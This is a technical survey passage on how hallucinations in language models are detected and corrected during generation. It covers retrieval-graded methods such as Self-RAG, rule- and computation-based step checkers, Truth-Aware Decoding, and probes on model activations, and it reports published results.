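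### Training the model to request and grade passages

FLARE works with an unmodified model, but in *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when it needs evidence and to judge whether its own sentences follow from that evidence. They added special tokens that the model writes alongside ordinary text. One token triggers a search. Others indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all, and how useful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

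Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 assign these grades to between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type. They used the examples to train a smaller grading model, whose grades matched GPT-4's more than 90% of the time on most types. The grading model then added the tokens to a set of 150,000 instructions and answers, and a retrieval program added passages. They trained Llama 2 on the result by ordinary next-token prediction. The finished model grades its own text without the separate grader.

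When Self-RAG writes an answer, it proceeds sentence by sentence. If the probability of the search token passes a threshold, a retrieval program fetches several passages and the model writes one candidate sentence for each. The program ranks the candidates by

score = p + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness,

where p is the probability of the sentence itself. Each of the other terms is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model gives to the best grade of that type. The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5. The numbers below are hypothetical.

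| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Support | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Usefulness | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Score with default weights** | **2.25** | **2.20** |
| **Score with the support weight doubled** | **3.05** | **2.50** |

The model assigns B a higher probability, but A scores slightly higher overall because its passage supports it. An operator can increase the weight on support without retraining the model. Asai and colleagues found that a higher weight produced better-supported citations but less fluent text. The program can also reject any candidate that the model grades as unsupported.

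To see what the grading adds, Asai and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on the same answers without the special tokens or passages, then gave it retrieved passages only at test time. The citation score in the table measures whether the cited passage fully supports the claim.

| 7B model | Biographies (FActScore) | ASQA, correct answers | ASQA, citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without retrieval | 44.5 | 7.9 | – |
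| Llama 2 with retrieval | 78.0 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 trained on the same answers, with retrieval | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 |
| Self-RAG | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 |

As with EVER, most of the gain in biographies came from retrieval, which added 33.5 points. Training the model to request and grade passages added about 3 more. On ASQA, Self-RAG answered no more questions correctly than the comparison model. It was far better at citing passages that support its claims, but the comparison model had not been trained to cite.

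The same network writes and grades each sentence, so one misunderstanding of a passage can affect both the sentence and its grade. Human annotators who looked at 50 samples mostly agreed with the grades, but Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still write claims that its citations do not fully support.

#### Later versions

Several later designs do more to prepare the evidence before the model starts writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Corrective RAG, which grades each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If none is correct, the program searches the web instead. If some are, it removes their irrelevant sentences before the model writes the answer. Corrective RAG does not check the finished answer. *Evolve* (2026) contrasts FLARE with its own approach, which assembles all the material in advance and has a small model write the answer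 in a single uninterrupted pass.

It is uncertain whether the gains from EVER, FLARE and Self-RAG carry over to current models. The methods were first tested on models from 2023 or earlier, and researchers still use those versions of the methods for comparison. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) includes the Llama 2 version of Self-RAG as a strong baseline. A current model gets more facts right without search, which leaves fewer errors for search to remove. But it may also use the retrieved passages better, as GPT-3.5 did in EVER's tests, where search removed a larger share of its unsupported claims than of Llama's.

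### How deployed systems check support

Chat assistants with a search tool resemble a variant of FLARE in which the model writes its own search requests. Jiang and colleagues tested this variant in 2023 by giving GPT-3.5 instructions and examples. GPT-3.5 answered 42.4% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, compared with 51.0% for the version that relies on token probabilities. The researchers judged the model's queries unreliable. Developers have since trained models to use search tools, and a reasoning model can now search, read the results and search again before it replies.

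Searching this way supplies evidence, but sentences in the reply may still not match the pages cited beside them. Brodsky, in *Can we trust the machines?*, reports a European Broadcasting Union study in which nearly half of major AI assistants' answers about current events misrepresented facts or fabricated citations. The figure counts both faults together, so it doesn't show how often a cited page was real but failed to support the claim.

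#### Microsoft's correction service

Cloud providers sell support checks as separate components that developers can attach to a model. Microsoft's groundedness detection, part of Azure AI Content Safety, compares a model's output with source documents and identifies content that the documents don't support, as The Decoder explains. Microsoft later added a correction feature, in preview in autumn 2024, that sends the model a request to correct the unsupported passage. Maginative's *Microsoft Launches New Correction Capability to Reduce AI Hallucinations* reports that customers wanted to do more with a detected error than block the answer.

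According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's new AI tool wants to find and fix AI-generated text*, the tool compares the AI's text with a supporting document that the user provides. For a summary of a company's earnings call, the document might be the transcript. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted by Slashdot, said that the feature uses both small and large language models to align the output with the documents. It works with any text-generating model, including other companies' models.

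This correction works on text that the model has already written, although Maginative calls it "real-time". It checks claims as the model writes only if a developer submits each sentence before letting the model continue.

In its announcement, Microsoft argues that correction helps remove obstacles to using generative AI in higher-stakes fields such as medicine and lets organisations offer chatbots to the public "with confidence". Neither claim measures how many errors the service finds or how many correct sentences it changes. According to The Decoder, Microsoft emphasises that the tool makes text more consistent with its sources but does not guarantee perfect accuracy.

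The difference matters when the source is wrong. If a customer uploaded an article that misprints Marie Curie's birth year and the model wrote the correct year, a service working as intended would replace that year with the misprint.

The Decoder mentions a similar Google feature that grounds answers from the Vertex AI platform in Google Search. Web search covers far more subjects than a set of uploaded documents, but the customer no longer chooses the sources.

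Some business systems pass text through several models. One may extract facts from documents, another summarise groups of related facts, and a third write the answer from the summaries. A checker that compares the answer only with the summaries will miss any error made earlier. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* splits the final answer into claims and checks whether the original text fully supports each one. It needs a record of the completed process, so it can find errors but cannot redirect the models while they work.

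#### Designs in Microsoft's patent applications

Microsoft has also applied for patents on systems that check an answer before or after the user sees it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Microsoft filed patent application on method for eliminating artificial intelligence hallucinations* (2024) summarises application 18/140,658, filed in April 2023. A model writes a response, and the system scores it against outside knowledge banks. If the score is poor, the system revises the response and scores it again before showing it to the user. The cycle resembles EVER's but operates on a whole response. A poor score means only that the response does not match the knowledge banks, which may lack the relevant fact.

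The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Seeks Patent to Limit Hallucinations in AI* describes another patent application, for a system that sends a verification request along with the user's question and asks the model for data on how it arrived at its answer. A separate component then checks whether the answer validly follows from the question. This leaves a record that an auditor can inspect, but a model can also invent an account of its reasoning, as GPT-4 did with its false factorisation of 9677.

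A patent application describes a design that a company wants to protect, but it doesn't establish that the company has built the system, that a product uses it, or that it reduces errors.

### Support by a page is not truth

All of these methods test whether a claim agrees with some text. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in EVER, which needs only a reference that supports a fact, even though the reference "might be incorrect". Unlike a human fact-checker, EVER does not consider who made a claim or when. Their test results have the same limitation, because FActScore measures agreement with Wikipedia.

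Wikipedia is at least more reliable than many pages that an open web search returns. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) warn that AI search tools depend on an internet where state-backed campaigns and commercial content farms try to influence what models present as fact.

Another language model may also have written the page. Mint's *What should we do when AI starts believing its own fiction?* reports The Guardian's finding that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to more than a dozen queries. An AI model writes Grokipedia's articles, and users can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text. If that model has invented a date and an assistant repeats it, a support check will find the date on the Grokipedia page and pass the claim.

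## Checking steps by computation and by rules

A search can only show that some page agrees with a claim, but a program can check certain claims directly, by calculating the answer or reading it from the record that defines it. A single multiplication would have refuted GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. A compiler can determine whether code follows the rules of its language, and a shop's database records whether an order is still pending. These checks need neither a search nor a second language model, and many take only milliseconds. However, few kinds of claim can be checked this way, and a program first has to find them in ordinary text.

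### An algebra checker

In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer describe an asynchronous checker for the equations a model writes while solving a mathematical problem.

1. The model's text arrives in small chunks. After each chunk, a program uses regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to find equations that the model has just completed. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.
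2. The program keeps only equations that seem to be identities, meaning that the two sides should always be equal. It drops definitions, which have a single symbol on one side, and equations with different symbols on the two sides. For example, it ignores x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which is a condition to solve.
3. SymPy, an algebra library, replaces the symbols with sample numbers and compares the two sides. The verdict is "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". Only "fails" interrupts the model.
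4. After a failure, the software discards everything that follows the wrong step but keeps the step itself. It then adds a short note, phrased as the model's own words, with the two values that disagree.
5. The model continues from the note. The software allows at most three rollbacks per question.

Suppose a model has to integrate 1/(x(x + 1)) from 1 to 2 and writes:

1/(x(x + 1)) = 1/x + 1/(x + 1)

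The plus sign between the two fractions on the right should be a minus. The equation passes the filters because x is the only variable on both sides. SymPy substitutes x = 2 and gets 1/6, or 0.167, on the left and 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.833, on the right. By then the model may have begun the next sentence, "Integrating each term gives". The software deletes those words and adds a note such as "Wait, that line is wrong: the left side is 0.167 and the right side is 0.833. I'll redo it."

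The note doesn't contain the correct equation, so the model has to find the mistake itself. If it now writes 1/x − 1/(x + 1), both sides give 0.167 and the integral comes to ln(4/3), about 0.288. With the wrong sign, it would have come to ln 3, about 1.099.

Comparing numbers is faster and more reliable than having SymPy simplify both sides symbolically, but agreement at the tested values doesn't prove that the two sides are always equal. For example, the false identity x² = 2x holds at x = 2, so the checker would catch it only by trying another value.

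### Results on symbolic mathematics

The test problems came from *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark by the same three researchers. They varied the symbols and numbers in 100 problems, on topics such as integrals, limits and differential equations, to produce 35,368 problems. The test of the checker used 2,700 of the easier ones. Three open models answered each problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

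| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers corrected at least once | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 7% |

For Qwen3-4B, the reported margins of error overlap slightly. Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds, and rollbacks discarded an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer, depending on the model. Most of the extra tokens came from the model redoing its work.

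To see where the gains came from, Elimelech and colleagues also ran the checker over the finished answers from the runs without corrections. Among answers with a flagged equation, accuracy was 10.2 percentage points higher with corrections for Qwen3-30B, 6.4 for Gemma and 6.0 for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on answers without a flag did not measurably change. The checker flagged about 54% of Qwen3-30B's answers, so the 10.2-point gain among them adds 5.5 points overall, almost the whole improvement. The test does not rule out that an instruction to redo a step helps wherever it appears, because no condition inserted the same note after correct steps.

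The corrections mainly helped models with problems they could already solve some of the time. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of four other attempts. Depending on the model, the checker found a failed equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, and correction fixed 21% to 51% of those answers.

Without corrections, 37.6% of Qwen3-30B's answers were wrong, and the checker flagged at most 72% of those, or 27% of all answers. But it flagged more than half of all answers, so about half of the flagged ones must have been correct without its help. In some of these, the model may have corrected its own mistake, and in others the flagged equation may have been valid. Elimelech and colleagues do not report a false positive rate.

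### Errors that the algebra checker misses

The checker tests each equation without using the problem statement. If the task were to integrate 1/(x(x + 2)) and the model integrated 1/(x(x + 1)) instead, every equation could hold and the answer would still be wrong. The checker also passes correct calculations that are part of a strategy that can't solve the problem, and it can't detect errors in prose, such as a false claim that "the series therefore converges".

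Ignoring the problem's conditions can also cause false alarms. If a problem specifies that x is positive, √(x²) = x is a valid step. But if SymPy tries x = −2, the left side is 2 and the right side is −2.

ASyMOB suits this kind of checker because it has no word problems, so a model never has to turn a description into a formula. Shalyt and colleagues found that letting models run their own code helped weaker models but made no difference to the most advanced ones. Elimelech and colleagues did not test a model that could call SymPy itself, so it is unclear how much automatic checks would help such a model.

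In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), a language model divides a finished physics solution into steps and writes a SymPy script to test each one. The model can interpret steps that pattern matching cannot, but it can also copy a step incorrectly, in which case SymPy tests the wrong calculation.

### interwhen: extracting the state of a task

Some tasks have strict rules but leave no equations to extract. For example, a model that plans a route through a maze may scatter its moves among guesses and revisions. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) handles this by forking the model at intervals. The software starts a separate run from the text so far and prompts it to list the current state, such as the position in the maze, the next move and the number of turns. The original run continues in the meantime.

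A program then tests the listed state against the rules. If a move goes through a wall, the system discards everything after the fork, adds the program's feedback and resumes from there. If the model still breaks the rules after five corrections, the system returns "No solution".

The test is deterministic, but a language model has to extract the state. In mazes, about 12,000 extractions produced 5 wrong states and 15 missing ones. A missing state produces no verdict, so the model continues.

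The table shows results for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B. The token counts include the forked runs.

| Task | What the program checks | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with interwhen | Tokens, relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | The expression uses the four given numbers and equals 24 | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% |
| Maze | Each move is legal and the count of turns is right | 88.5% | 97.7% | 133% |
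| SpatialMap (positions of places) | Each claim fits the positions in the question | 74.7% | 84.7% | 153% |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | The assignments fit all the clues | 79.2% | 92.2% | 103% |
| VERINA (writing code) | The code compiles | 56.1% | 71.6% | 134% |

#### Does the timing matter?

Bhat and colleagues also ran the same programs only on finished answers, allowing up to four attempts in both designs. The tests of Streaming-VR and EVER did not include this comparison.

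In Game of 24, checking early and checking at the end were equally accurate, at 99.5%, because the finished expression contains everything the program needs to check it. Checking early used 69% of the tokens of an unchecked run, compared with 106% for checking at the end.

In mazes, accuracy was 97.9% with checks along the way and 88.8% with checks at the end. The final answer may be just a number of turns, which doesn't show whether the route was legal. Checks at the end used no extra tokens, so they apparently never led to a second attempt. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from checking the route, which a system could also do by saving the moves and testing them afterwards.

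Code provides better evidence for early checks, because a compiler can also test the finished program, which allows a comparison between early and late checks. Accuracy was 76.5% with checks along the way and 64.0% with checks at the end, for a similar number of tokens. However, a compiler cannot detect when code that compiles does the wrong thing.

#### Rules for agents

An agent's tool calls are easier to check than its reasoning, because ordinary software can read them directly. interwhen tests any call that would change a record before the call takes effect. Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn written company policies into code. One rule for a shop, for example, requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment method.

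On simulated telecom support tasks, where the agent received the customer's details at the start, these rules raised Qwen3-30B's success rate from 32% to 42%. The researchers then examined a small number of runs and added rules that the policy had left out, which raised the rate to 71%. Finally, they had a small language model read each request and list the tool calls it should require, which brought the rate to 87%, the paper's headline result.

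Some of the added rules fit the benchmark more closely than the policy. For instance, the policy allowed a customer to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A company's own policy could have similar gaps, and someone would have to find them.

Policies can also be vague, such as one safety benchmark's rule against using tools before obtaining the necessary information. On that benchmark, checks based on the policy raised the safety score from 49% to 58%, and adding checks based on each user's request raised it to 72%. With both kinds of checks, the helpfulness score on tasks the agent could do safely fell to 89%, from 98% without checks.

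In another version, the model also writes a proof that the checking code matches a formal specification of the policy. This version reached 84% on the telecom tasks. A person still has to confirm that the specification means the same as the written policy.

#### When interruptions help

Bhat and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to work out when a checker improves the result. At each step, a correct run goes wrong with probability δ, and a wrong run recovers by itself with probability γ. Over a long run, the share of steps in a correct state is γ/(γ + δ).

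A checker changes both probabilities. Let r be its recall, f its false positive rate, c the chance that feedback fixes a real error and s the chance that a correct run stays correct after a false alarm. Then:

- the probability of staying correct is a = (1 − f)(1 − δ) + fs
- the probability of recovering is b = rc + (1 − r)γ
- the long-run share of correct steps is b/(1 − a + b)

With hypothetical values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, 67% of steps are correct in the long run without a checker. Adding a checker with r = 0.6, c = 0.5, f = 0.05 and s = 0.8 raises the share to 78%. If f is instead 0.3 and s is 0.5, the share is 63%, which is worse than having no checker. Deterministic checks are therefore appealing in large part because their false positive rates are low.

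### Truth-Aware Decoding: blocking false tokens

The algebra checker and interwhen send the model back after it makes a mistake. In *Truth-Aware Decoding*, Alpay and Alakkad (2025) propose blocking false statements before the model writes them. Their method uses a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts such as "Canberra, capital of, Australia". Before each token, a set of rules called an oracle marks every token in the vocabulary as safe or unsafe, given the text so far. The software then picks the most probable safe token.

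Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1. Software that always picks the most likely token would write "Sydney". The oracle rules out "Sydney" and "Melbourne", leaving only "Canberra". If no token is safe, the system stops generating. In another version, the system looks up more facts when the combined probability of the safe tokens is too low, and abstains if it is still too low afterward.

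Alpay and Alakkad prove that the output always agrees with the knowledge base if the oracle is sound. An oracle is sound if adding an approved token to text that agrees with the knowledge base always produces text that also agrees. The proof goes one token at a time. Empty text agrees, and each approved token preserves the agreement. The proof is valid, but it assumes the hard part, which is that the oracle never approves an error.

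A sound oracle could still block true statements, so a further theorem assumes that the oracle is also complete, meaning it approves every true continuation. Under both assumptions, when the output first departs from some true text, the token the software picked is at least as probable as the one in that text. Alpay and Alakkad also prove that an incomplete oracle makes at least one true text impossible to write.

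The paper does not show that anyone can build such an oracle for real text. It gives a "numerical example" in which accuracy rises from 72% to 89% on 1,000 prompts, but names no model or dataset. The only oracle that Alpay and Alakkad prove sound has a three-token vocabulary of "fact", "support" and "filler". It forbids "filler", and when they run it for three steps it produces "fact, fact, fact".

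Speed is also a problem. Alpay and Alakkad estimate that testing 50,000 possible tokens at each of 128 steps would take 256 seconds. Their estimate falls to 7.7 seconds when they assume that the system can skip most tokens and test the rest in batches.

### How much factual writing a program can check

Any oracle needs a policy for facts that are missing from its knowledge base. A database might contain Marie Curie's birthplace and Nobel Prizes, but probably not the books beside her bed. If the oracle approves only what the database contains, it blocks the claim that she kept Polish poems there, even if the claim is true. If it approves anything the database doesn't contradict, it passes the claim even if the model invented it. The oracle then guarantees only that the text is consistent with the knowledge base, which doesn't make the claim true.

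To rule out both kinds of error, the database would have to contain every fact the model might mention. For ordinary factual writing, databases are far from meeting that condition. Annotators in the study by Song and colleagues could not judge about 42% of claims even with Google results, and a structured database covers much less than the web.

The oracle also has to recognise a fact in any wording. Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire when Curie was born there, so "Curie was born in the Russian Empire" is true. A program that compared its wording with a database entry for "Warsaw, Poland" would reject it. A language model could interpret the sentence, but its mistakes would affect the verdict.

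Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, measured how much reasoning a program can check. They had a language model translate finished reasoning into a formal language. A program tested whatever it could run, and a language model judged the rest. In competition mathematics, the program handled 81% of the checks on calculation steps and 11% of the checks on the problem's constraints. In puzzles where the model had to infer from a story how two people were related, the program handled only 3% and 1%, respectively.

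Replacing the program with a language model lowered accuracy only modestly, even in mathematics, where it fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On the largest robot-planning tasks, accuracy fell from 82% to 77%.

Knowledge-base checks are most realistic where the database record itself establishes the fact. An airline's booking system determines whether a passenger has a reserved seat, and a company's order system determines whether an order is pending. A register of court cases can also expose an invented case number, but it can't show whether a real case supports the argument that cites it.

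## Detecting hallucinations from the model's internal signals

Programs can check only a small part of ordinary factual writing, and searching for evidence takes seconds per sentence. Other checkers look for signs of hallucination in the model itself, without using evidence while it writes. They use its next-token probabilities, disagreement among its repeated answers, or its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token.

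### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost almost nothing to use, because the model computes them anyway. FLARE relies on them to decide when to search. A common summary is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it rises as the model divides the probability among more tokens.

High entropy can have harmless causes. After "Marie Curie", a model may split the probability among "was", "won" and "discovered", each of which could lead to a true sentence. In *HalluCana*, Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) don't use entropy alone to detect hallucinations, because a model can be uncertain about which topic to discuss next as well as about the facts.

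### Disagreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty about meaning rather than wording:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A language model groups answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question asks for the capital of France.
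3. A program computes the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, the probability of a group is its share of the ten answers.

If six of ten answers give one birthplace, three give another and one gives a third, the semantic entropy with natural logarithms is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if each gave a different birthplace.

Semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one attempt to the next. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, the model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. The grouping can go wrong, though. In one case it separated "1998"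 from "1 October 1998", which made a correct answer look uncertain.

Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and grouping them adds more model calls. Long texts need further steps because a model that rewrites a sentence of a biography may write about the person's family one time and their profession the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model that wrote the biography then answered each question three more times. This process is too slow for most real-time checks.

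### Activations

At every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has thousands of entries in a large model. A linear probe turns this list, h, into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the sigmoid function σ to convert the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant. In a toy example with three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.5. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability is σ(0.3) = 0.57.

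Running a probe adds very little computation. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes match methods that need many samples while using as little as a hundredth of the computation. Its tests covered open models with up to 405 billion parameters. But a probe needs access to activations, which users of closed models usually lack, and it needs labelled examples, whose quality matters a great deal. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a simple classifier that read the model's last hidden state had an average AUC of 0.69, well below that of semantic entropy, and it did worse on question sets unlike its training data.

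### Confident falsehoods

All three signals can miss a false claim that the model learned as a fact. If the training text often repeats the myth that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school, the model may give the claim a high probability and repeat it in all ten answers. Its activations may also resemble those for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

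A probe learns from outside labels, so it could in principle recognise some of these errors. But Li and colleagues found that probes partly measure how familiar the subject is. They trained one classifier on whether the model's answers were correct, and another on how often the entities in a question appeared together in the model's training text. The two classifiers' predictions had a correlation of 0.63, even though the second was never trained on correctness labels. Widespread myths are also familiar, so a probe could mistake them for correct claims. The classifier trained on correctness was better at judging single sentences, so familiarity doesn't account for everything it learned.

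### Labelling invented entities

The most detailed test of probes on long answers is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues. They used web search to label the training data, so that the finished probe would not need it:

1. A model such as Llama-3.3-70B writes long answers to prompts that call for many details. The prompts cover biographies, court cases, research with citations and specialised topics in fields such as medicine.
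2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, lists the entities in each answer and labels them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A real name counts as supported only if it is also correct in its sentence.
3. A program treats the last two labels as "hallucinated" and gives every token in the entity the same label. It discards any entity that doesn't appear word for word in the answer, because the labelling model occasionally invents one.

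Entities suit this purpose because they have exact positions in the text. SAFE rewrites each claim, so its verdicts don't correspond to particular tokens. Labelling one long answer took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.70. The full training set for the two main models had about 25,000 answers, including short answers to trivia questions.

#### The span-maximum loss

Training adjusts the probe to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the probe's scores disagree with the labels. For a single token with score p, Obeso and colleagues use binary cross-entropy (BCE), which equals −ln p if the token's label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) if it is not.

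Applying this to every token causes a problem, because an entity is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Suppose the probe gives "born" and "in" a score of 0.1 and the year a score of 0.9. If the year is wrong, the losses for the three parts are 2.30, 2.30 and 0.11, so most of the loss comes from "born" and "in", which are not errors.

The span-maximum loss uses only the highest score in the entity, so the loss here is 0.11. If the year is correct, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.30, and training pushes the highest score down. The probe therefore learns to give at least one high score to a hallucinated entity and only low scores to a correct one. The full formula combines both approaches:

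loss = (1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum is over all tokens, the second is over all entities, and y is the label. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, which are far more numerous. During training, ω rises from 0, where every token contributes to the loss, to 1, where only the highest score in each entity does.

#### Optional adapters

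A linear probe leaves the model unchanged. Obeso and colleagues also tested low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights added to the layers before the probe. The adapters make hallucinations easier to detect but also change what the model writes.

Unconstrained adapters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 70.9% to 63.4%. GPT-4.1 preferred the modified model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Obeso and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the original token probabilities, which raised MMLU accuracy to 71.2% and the preference rate to 53%. The AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890, still above the linear probe's 0.854. The main results for adapters come from a weaker constraint, under which the preference rate was 34%, so an operator who wants to preserve the model's answers should expect slightly worse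 detection than those results show.

### Detection results

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers and HealthBench contains medical questions, which the probes did not see in training. TriviaQA has short trivia questions.

| Signal | LongFact, AUC | LongFact, recall at a 10% false positive rate | HealthBench, AUC | TriviaQA, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
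| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Probes were clearly better on long answers than asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination. Asking the model worked poorly, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.68 for the two Llama models. The usefulness of a single flag also depends on how common hallucinations are.

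The comparison may understate how well semantic entropy works. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they differed. Some continuations may differ because the model changes the subject, a problem Farquhar and colleagues avoided by writing a question for each claim. On TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. This removed questions that the model gets right only some of the time, where repeated sampling should be especially useful.

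#### Other models and mathematics

Probes also work on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models and tested each probe on the other models' answers. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for the model's own answers. A probe on an open model can therefore monitor a closed model, though the text has to be run through the open model too. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text may contain correct facts that the smaller model being probed never learned.

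The length of the training answers mattered more than the choice of model. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of specialised probes when tested on trivia questions, while probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, even with more training data. This gap may help explain why probes looked weaker in earlier tests that used short questions.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probes predicted whether the final answer was wrong. The solutions have no labelled entities, so each solution's score was its highest token score. The AUC was 0.86 for the linear probe and 0.88 with adapters, against 0.79 for semantic entropy. Solution length is unlikely to explain the whole result. Harder problems may need longer solutions, which give a probe more chances to produce a high score, but token entropy had the same advantage and reached only 0.69.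 The probes seem to detect some more general sign of error.

### Errors in the labels

These results measure agreement with Claude's labels, so Obeso and colleagues also tested the labels. They had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors into 100 texts. The labelling process found 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%. It also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. In a separate check, a person who searched the web without seeing the labels agreed with 42 of 50 of them.

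The process correctly labelled every inserted error that it listed as an entity, and missed only those it didn't list. The main test scores only listed entities, so its 72% recall excludes similar omissions in real answers, and recall over all errors could be lower. The false labels also give a probe credit for flagging correct entities that Claude marked as hallucinated.

Obeso and colleagues warn that Wikipedia text is probably easier to verify than a model's natural hallucinations. When they relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, the AUC rose by about 0.01, so the results don't depend on one labelling model. But two models from the same developer may make similar mistakes. Labelling entities works less well for false relations between real entities, such as a claim that a scientist received a prize that someone else won.

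### Stopping the answer

The simplest real-time use of a probe is to stop the model and have it abstain. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using adapters trained with the penalty that preserves the model's behaviour. If any token's score exceeded 0.5, the software replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and answered 27.9% of those correctly. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and answered 50.4% of those correctly. The table converts the reported rates for all five models into answers per 1,000 questions.

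| Model | Correct, no probe | Wrong, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Dropping the same number of answers at random would have removed 75% of each. The probe therefore separates correct answers from wrong ones better than chance, but Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too high for practical use. SimpleQA is also hard for these models, so there were many errors to remove.

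A high probe score could trigger a search instead of an abstention, so a false alarm would delay a correct answer rather than suppress it. Developers can also use probe scores as rewards in training. Other methods try to repair the text during generation without outside evidence.

### Looking ahead with HalluCana

HalluCana, which Li and colleagues developed at Amazon, tests possible continuations before the model selects one. It uses two small classifiers that take the model's hidden states as input.

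1. The first classifier runs before the model writes anything. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the system abstains if the score is too low.
2. While the model writes, the software looks for steps with high entropy, where several continuations are likely.
3. At such a step, it takes the three most probable tokens and continues each one to a length of up to eight tokens.
4. The second classifier reads the hidden state at the end of each branch. The software removes branches with very low scores and chooses among the rest by combining the classifier's score with the model's own.
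5. If no branch passes, the software writes a full stop.

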